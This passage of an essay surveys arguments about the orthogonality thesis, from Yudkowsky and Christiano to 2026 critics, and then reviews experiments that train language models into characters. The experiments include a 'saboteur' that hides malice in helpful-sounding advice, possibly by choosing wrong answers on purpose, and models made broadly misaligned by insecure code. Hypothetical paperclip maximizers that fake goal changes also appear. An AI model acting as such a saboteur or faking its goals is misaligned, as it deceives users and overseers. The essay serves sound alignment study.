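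Yudkowsky bases this premise on research into "tiling" agents, which can build successors with the same goals. By early 2017 researchers had described agents that could reason about themselves and stay stable with any utility function. The computing time they need is roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they consider. If a proposition of size $n$ took $2^{2^n}$ steps, one of size 10 would take about 10<sup>308</sup>. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life must therefore believe that faster versions could exist with that goal but not with the goal of making paperclips. He has a point against people who expect every AI to become kind, but Geraschenko was not one of them. Geraschenko thought that arguments about unlimited agents covered a wider range of minds than anyone needs to care about.

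### Efficiency and the 99 percent

Readers of Arbital could vote on how probable they thought the thesis was, and some, including Yudkowsky, put it at 99 percent. Christiano was surprised, and asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" could include a stupid search made powerful by unlimited computing power, or whether the agent had to be highly efficient. He thought only the second reading made sense if "can exist" referred to physical possibility, because any physical system probably has limited resources. He wrote that 99 percent "seems clearly crazy" on that reading.

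Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could exist that was, say, 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, in which the maximizer's relative efficiency should approach 100 percent as the agents became more sophisticated. He would call the thesis "very likely" if the standard were 50 percent efficiency, but he considered 99 percent confidence far too high even then.

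In a longer reply on Arbital, he described three ways the thesis might fail. In the first, a powerful agent has many internal processes, some of which tend to multiply at the expense of its overall goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort. An agent that only wanted to spread its own influence could spend less effort on this and let competition change its character.

The second possibility is that some useful algorithms are naturally suited to optimizing what an agent senses. An agent that cared about the outside world might always have to use a fixed fraction of its resources to redirect those algorithms toward its goals.

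The third is that an agent's goal may have to shape its behaviour in detail, without general-purpose machinery that could serve every goal. An agent with a complicated goal would then have more work to do. A goal that took up only 0.0000001 percent of the agent's storage could not guide its smaller operations. The agent could instead want whatever is written in a certain envelope, but even this indirect description might be longer than a description of the simplest goals.

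As described, these cases mostly threaten the strong thesis, since an agent that spends a tenth of its resources on staying loyal to its goal can still be extremely intelligent. Christiano expected the thesis to be more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so its failure would probably be bad news. On Arbital, Yudkowsky also reports a more serious suggestion from Christiano, that perhaps only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. If few goals were stable and the limits were set by physics, the weak thesis would fail for every agent that could actually exist.

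Christiano would not put 99 percent confidence even in a weaker form of the thesis that ignores efficiency. The only robust argument he saw was that agents with unlimited computing power can probably have any goal, and he found even that "a bit dicey". Regardless of the three cases, he thought nobody understood the subject well enough to be so confident. That seems right, since much of the argument concerned agents that no computer could run.

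He did not think a small loss of efficiency would matter much in practice, and gave a toy model to show why. Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two, and one of them has a 5 percent handicap. More exactly, the logarithm of each project's productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two vary independently, the difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.69, or about 0.98. The handicap shifts that difference by ln 0.95, or about −0.051. The weaker project therefore wins with probability

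$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right)=\Phi(-0.052)\approx 0.48,$$

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. A project that was only half as productive would still win about 24 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on luck. If productivity varied by a factor of only 1.1, the project with the 5 percent handicap would win about 35 percent of the time. Christiano noted that the handicap also matters more when there are more competitors and over long periods, as luck averages out. Allowing for his other views, he put the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He worried more that someone would carelessly judge a method 10 percent as effective as its rival when it is only 0.0001 percent as effective.

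### Weak and strong by environment

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, use "weak" and "strong" for a different distinction. Their strong thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment, while their weak thesis requires only that, for each such pair, the two are compatible in at least some environment. They offer counterexamples only to the strong thesis, and they added the word "Strong" to their title between the January 2020 preprint and the version published that December.

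In the counterexamples given by Miller and colleagues, an agent changes its final goal because others can see what it wants. Suppose a paperclip maximizer promises Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, paying her would only waste paperclips, so it will not pay. Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the agent visibly alters itself so that it hates breaking promises, she can trust it, and it may end up with more paperclips. Acting honestly while keeping its old goal would not work, because Alice is responding to the goal. Miller and colleagues add that a more intelligent agent would probably understand such situations better and modify itself to suit them, so its goal would depend on its intelligence.

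The pressure is greatest where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, do not coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind. Miller and colleagues let $p$ be the share of an agent's utility function devoted to influencing other agents. If a higher $p$ brings more resources, each agent must raise its own to keep up, and $p$ approaches 1. Different agents might then end up with nearly the same goal. A former paperclip maximizer would probably still care slightly about paperclips, because it would have accepted only changes it expected to produce more of them. An agent far more powerful than everyone else does not need to change its goal, so the weak thesis still holds.

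The counterexamples require that other agents can detect a real change of goal, because otherwise the paperclip maximizer would do better to fake one. If they can, the counterexamples refute the strong thesis as Miller and colleagues define it. But that thesis is easy to refute, because it fails in any world whose inhabitants reliably destroy whatever wants paperclips. Such a world less clearly refutes Yudkowsky's strong thesis. The agent's enemies would not make its planning more complicated, though someone who made paperclips only for money might escape attack and so make more. Conversely, if paperclip maximizers needed 10 percent more computing power in every environment, Yudkowsky's strong thesis would be false, but Miller and colleagues' could still be true.

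### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to an argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which makes the argument invalid.

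In the premise about superintelligence, they take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, so a being that surpasses people in virtually every domain should be able to do this too. In the orthogonality thesis, they take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, has superhuman skill of this kind but threatens nobody, because it deals only with the game.

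To be dangerous, a Go-playing AI would have to realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI capable of these thoughts could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

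The general is a poor example for their purpose. She gives up an instrumental goal, winning the battle, but keeps the goal it served, winning the war. An AI that reconsidered its plans as freely as she does could be very dangerous without ever questioning its final goal.

Häggström replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can hardly think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximizer could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes might. But it would judge any alternative by how many paperclips would result, so it would rarely change its goal except under pressure from other agents. In his example, a stronger AI demands that the maximizer adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximizer agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain-sized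 heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström responds to the claim that a Go-playing AI cannot have certain thoughts by distinguishing between considering a proposition and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any proposition that people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He says the same of the proposition that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To an AI that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the proposition is false.

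This answer is incomplete, since the AI could also understand what people mean by such words and agree that, in their sense, the proposition is true. Häggström has a better answer for that case. The AI might work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still not care about them. His answer fails only if moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, which he admits he cannot rule out.

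In the weak thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, so the charge of ambiguity does not affect it. Müller and Cannon worry that superhuman planning would require an understanding of agents, their intentions and their ethical reflection. That could threaten the weak thesis, but they grant that a superintelligence with purely instrumental abilities is possible.

Häggström also reports Armstrong's suggestion that an AI's final goal might change as the AI revises itself and eventually become stable. If the orthogonality thesis is right, almost any goal could become stable, but if an objective morality compels every sufficiently intelligent agent, only one could. There could also be an intermediate number of stable goals, and builders would then have to choose a starting goal that led to a tolerable one. If the stable goals were few and the same for every possible design, most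 goals would be impossible for any agent to keep as it became more intelligent, whether or not any of the stable goals was morally right.

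## Critics who grant the possibility and reject stronger claims, 2022 to 2026

After ten years of use, people were applying the word "orthogonality" to claims of very different strength. In 2022 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum separated three of them:

- High intelligence can go with almost any set of motives, so AI will not necessarily be benign.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly.
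- Intelligence and motives are statistically independent, or nearly so. Learning how intelligent an agent is tells you almost nothing about what it wants.

The critic thought the claim about possibility easy to defend, the claim about a substantial chance plausible, and the claim of independence much harder to defend. The critic complained that people defend the possibility when challenged, then reason as if they had established independence. They then add that only a tiny fraction of all goals is compatible with human survival, and conclude that disaster is almost certain.

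Even if an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence, it doesn't follow that superintelligence would lead to disaster. If 99 percent of weak AIs had kind goals, then 99 percent of superintelligent ones would too. To predict disaster, one must also assume that an AI's goal is something like a random draw from all possible goals.

The critic partly blamed Bostrom and Armstrong but did not accuse either of trying to mislead. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", and Bostrom's picture of axes along which agents "freely vary" encourages that reading. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" sounds like a remark about probability. He also argued mainly against Convergence, and refuting it does not rule out a strong correlation between intelligence and goals. The criticism of their wording seems fair, though Bostrom's footnote about logical possibility should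 have warned a careful reader.

The critic ran two small polls on how people understood the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 respondents said it implied no relationship between intelligence and final goals, or only an extremely weak one, but some may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither strictly implies the other. In a reworded second poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early comment that "no statistical relationship" was clearly false probably discouraged others from choosing that option. The critic's best guess was that between 20 and 80 percent of effective altruists familiar with the thesis believed the independence version, and the polls hardly support a narrower range.

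We have ordinary reasons to expect some correlation between intelligence and goals. Most developers would rather not wipe out the world, and that alone may make most advanced AIs friendly if friendly AI is not vastly harder to build than other kinds. Or the easiest route to general intelligence may be to copy evolved brains, including their motives. Neither possibility conflicts with the weak thesis.

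Defenders reply that the thesis was only meant to answer people who think intelligence guarantees morality. One made this point in a comment on *Orthogonality is expensive*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Another reader of the forum post noted that Yudkowsky, after arguing from orthogonality that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, immediately says there are "further reasons" why it might be hard to solve. The reader thereby defends Yudkowsky against the charge of resting everything on the thesis, but concedes the critic's main point, that the thesis supplies no probabilities. The thesis still matters to anyone who was counting on intelligence to make AI safe, because it removes a reason for their confidence.

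### The cost of flexibility

Millidge's engineering objection concerned only whether a finished AI can be given a new goal while it runs, not whether an AI can be designed for any goal. He first drew this distinction in a footnote and moved it into the main text after a reader complained that design was the whole point of the thesis.

A fully flexible agent keeps forecasting, planning and reward separate, as AIXI does, so anyone can replace the reward function without changing the rest. But planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation. Many reinforcement-learning systems therefore learn a policy, which maps situations directly to actions, or learn to estimate how much reward a situation will bring. They do most of the computation once, in training, and what they learn is specific to one reward function.

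Some agents learn only what their reward makes relevant. A game-playing agent that gets points for coins may never learn to tell red doors from blue ones if the colour of the doors makes no difference to the coins. Nobody can then simply tell it to open the red ones. Keeping information that might serve some other goal takes memory and computation, so Millidge did not think full flexibility was the default or the ideal.

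This is convincing as an account of the agents he had in mind, such as the original deep Q-learning systems. But it hardly counts against the weak thesis, because a paperclip maximizer never needs to change its goal and could specialize in paperclips as thoroughly as the game-player specialized in coins.

Language models have since made considerable flexibility affordable, because developers train one expensive model and users then give it thousands of different tasks in ordinary words. A commenter on Millidge's essay called this a limited orthogonality, covering the goals that a human might plausibly have. This flexibility was also incomplete in the models of early 2025. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then tested whether the model applied those abilities to a larger task. Most models did not apply them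 fully, especially when they had to gather information. Like Armstrong's examples of people working for money or under threat, this flexibility is better evidence about instrumental goals than about final ones.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed at the strong thesis. She read it as a claim about the length of programs. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program for something. On her reading, the strong thesis says roughly that

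$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{a constant}.$$

She thinks this is false because a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it. A mind that already looks for algebraic structures in the world needs few extra instructions to value them. If the overlap saves 20 bits, and each extra bit halves a program's probability, the agent is about a million times more likely than the sum implies.

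An overlap between what intelligence requires and what some goals require is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be correlated. It is less clearly an objection to Yudkowsky's strong thesis, which denies that any tractable goal brings extra difficulty. The overlap means that an agent with one of those goals requires less than the sum of the two requirements, but it doesn't make an agent that pursues paperclips any harder to build. If a designer can attach the description of a goal to a general planner, no agent requires much more than that sum.

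Taylor thinks that as agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change but do not all converge on the same point. She calls this obliqueness, because an oblique line is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another. One argument for it starts from limited computing power. Ideal agents revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximize expected utility, but no real agent can do either exactly in a complicated world. Agents of low intelligence will have beliefs and preferences far from that ideal. Highly intelligent agents will come closer, partly because traders could otherwise exploit them, as in Geraschenko's example of circular preferences. The form of an agent's preferences therefore depends on its intelligence.

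She finds a model of this in logical induction, an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets as it finds proofs. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that they can be neither proved nor disproved. Their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, but they shift along the way to fit the probabilities of other statements. If an agent stored its values as undecidable statements, thinking longer would change them without forcing them towards one answer. That seems right for such an agent, but thinking longer would not change the values of an agent whose designer had written its utility function as a fixed formula, although its estimates of how well it was doing would still change.

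### The same choices from different beliefs

Taylor also argues that beliefs and values can trade places. Suppose an agent thinks two worlds equally likely. Act $a$ is worth 10 in the first world and nothing in the second, and act $b$ is worth 8 in the second and nothing in the first. The expected values are

$$a: \tfrac12 \times 10 = 5, \qquad b: \tfrac12 \times 8 = 4,$$

so it chooses $a$. Now double the weight of the first world and halve everything the agent could gain there. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected values become

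$$a: \tfrac23 \times 5 \approx 3.33, \qquad b: \tfrac13 \times 8 \approx 2.67.$$

Both have shrunk by a third, and the agent still chooses $a$. Nobody could tell from this choice whether the agent thinks the first world is more likely or cares more about what happens there. Since intelligence clearly restricts an agent's beliefs, Taylor infers that it probably restricts values too.

She considers this weaker than her argument from limited computing power, and the trade doesn't show that becoming better at learning would push an agent towards any particular values. If both versions of the agent see evidence that is three times as probable in the second world, the original now values $a$ at 2.5 and $b$ at 6, the altered one values them at 2 and 4.8, and both switch to $b$. They learn equally well and differ only in their starting weights, which the evidence multiplies but doesn't replace.

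Taylor's argument from ontology is harder to answer. People care about food and friends, but physics describes the world in terms of fields and particles. If an agent that values paperclips learns a better theory of physics, it has to decide which arrangements of the things in that theory count as paperclips. This translation is easy when the agent's old picture of the world was just less detailed than the new one, but often the old picture was wrong and several translations fit it about equally well. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for choosing among them. One reader replied that not knowing of a method is very weak evidence that none exists.

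Taylor thinks these arguments count against the strong thesis and cast some doubt on the weak one, since some values might not fit any realistic picture of the world, and preferences far from the ideal might limit an agent's intelligence. A commenter replied that the weak thesis still holds for any coherent utility function defined over an ontology close to reality. This seems right, since an agent that revises its definition of a paperclip may still care nothing for people. Taylor says that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible, and in a later post she allows that some architecture may be orthogonal even if almost none are. She guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees and the commenter guesses 60, though Taylor adds that it is unclear what question she is answering.

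### Whether narrow goals would lose

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, that a machine can understand human morality without adopting it, and that no argument persuades every mind. The essay rejects the expectation that an AI that repeatedly improves itself will keep some petty goal it picked up in training.

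He argues that to keep wanting paperclips, an agent must preserve the concept through every change in its understanding of physics and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that values intelligence and power for their own sake does not need to make this effort, so it should win over time. Following the philosopher Nick Land, he expects the winners to converge on increasing their own intelligence, and he does not expect them to be kind to humans.

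He offers human history as weak evidence. Evolution gave people drives for status and exploration, and intelligence developed these into pursuits such as rocketry and category theory. But nobody designed humans to keep their original goals, and an AI that wanted to keep its own might take precautions that people could not.

The argument also needs an estimate of how much work it takes to translate "paperclip" into a new physics. If the amount is fixed, it takes up a smaller share of the agent's resources as the agent grows. Christiano had earlier worried about agents that must devote a constant fraction of their resources to staying loyal to a goal, and only a burden like that would keep hindering a very large agent. The essay doesn't show that translation requires a constant fraction.

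A single agent might also defeat all its rivals early and face no further competition. The author calls this the strongest objection. He answers that such an agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, police its descendants and anticipate threats it cannot fully model. But an agent can use intelligence to guard its paperclips without valuing intelligence for its own sake. In the comments, he compares dominant agents to the British Empire, which was inventive at its height and later fell apart. But an empire could not copy its rulers' goals exactly into every official, as an artificial agent might do with its copies.

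To his credit, he lists findings that would count against him:

- More capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology.
- Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited and do not drift towards broader ones.
- Agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
- Reflection does not unsettle parochial goals in people or AIs.
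- A single agent locks in a narrow goal before competition can affect it.

Commenters mostly objected that he was arguing against the wrong claim. One said that competition obviously favours some goals over others, but that even the strong thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch. Another disputed the suggestion that a reflective agent would drop a goal on noticing that it was an accident of training, arguing that people know evolution gave them their values by accident and still keep them. A third said that ants do very well without much intelligence, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-changing agents might beat clever ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future.

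### Values as a filter on what to think about

In August 2026 Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, denied in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence can work separately from values at all, a position the April essay had avoided. His reason is the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup> versions. No computer could score them all, so a mind needs values to decide what deserves attention, and Heylighen thinks a single rigid goal cannot do this in an open world.

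If he is right, paperclip maximizers are impossible rather than just improbable, which would threaten the weak thesis. But chess programs are evidence against his claim. They have one rigid goal and cannot search 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, yet they beat every human because they have learned which positions tend to lead to a win. The real world is far more varied than chess, which may make such shortcuts much harder to learn. But he gives no reason why a mind with many values could use them and a mind that wants only paperclips could not.

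Heylighen is more persuasive about how language models acquire their values. They learn to continue human writing, most of which condemns murder, so they tend to condemn it too. He says there is no chance that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would propose using people as raw material, unless perhaps it had been trained on the commentary on Bostrom's story. That exception matters because the values a model absorbs depend on which writing its developers choose. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on differing amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. More text about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training weakened these effects without removing them.

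### Language models with unusual characters

Researchers can also change an already capable model's character and then measure what it has lost. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with three small open models and 11 characters, including a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character, had a larger model play the character, and trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. They then trained the small model on 12,000 transcripts of its own self-descriptions and conversations with itself.

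They tested three of the characters on five standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for the original models, a character that loves all living beings, and the saboteur. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC consists of science questions, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test everyday inference.

| Model | Character | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
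|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 67.4 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| | Loving | 65.3 | 58.4 | 45.4 | 58.6 | 71.6 |
| | Saboteur | 53.9 | 41.9 | 34.1 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 74.1 | 59.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 | 59.5 |
| | Loving | 74.4 | 60.5 | 47.4 | 59.3 | 70.0 |
| | Saboteur | 73.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Original | 60.6 | 59.0 | 43.9 | 50.1 | 61.2 |
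| | Loving | 59.2 | 57.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| | Saboteur | 56.8 | 49.3 | 35.8 | 53.8 | 61.8 |

The saboteur version of Llama lost 13.5 points on MMLU, while Qwen's lost 0.6, well within the margin of error. All three saboteurs did worse on ARC and TruthfulQA. Malice could have made the models less capable, or they could have known the right answers and chosen wrong ones, since they were instructed to mislead people and trained on data with many subtly wrong answers. The test scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

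Other experiments suggest that the wrong answers caused much of the loss in capability. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained two models on either the replies of an "evil" character or incorrect advice with no particular character behind it. The incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects, while the evil character left them almost unchanged. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) covers four larger model families, including GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general. None showed a detectable loss on MMLU, though a test of 228 questions could easily miss a small one.

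A model can score well on multiple-choice tests and still have lost other abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. On a test of conversation, these models scored 85.7 percent as well as the original. Much of the loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues used a different training method to install the same rules, so the first method caused at least part of it. None of 11 earlier studies that gave models unusual behaviours had fully measured general conversational ability.

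These results fit the weak thesis, but they support only a very small part of it. An inclination to mislead people may not be a final goal, and a handful of characters is little evidence about more or less every goal. The models that Maiya and colleagues trained all had fewer than 10 billion parameters and were far from superintelligent. They had acquired their abilities before anyone changed their characters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model that was a saboteur from the start could have learned as much. A large loss of ability in every model would not have refuted the thesis either, since some other design might have kept both the character and the ability.
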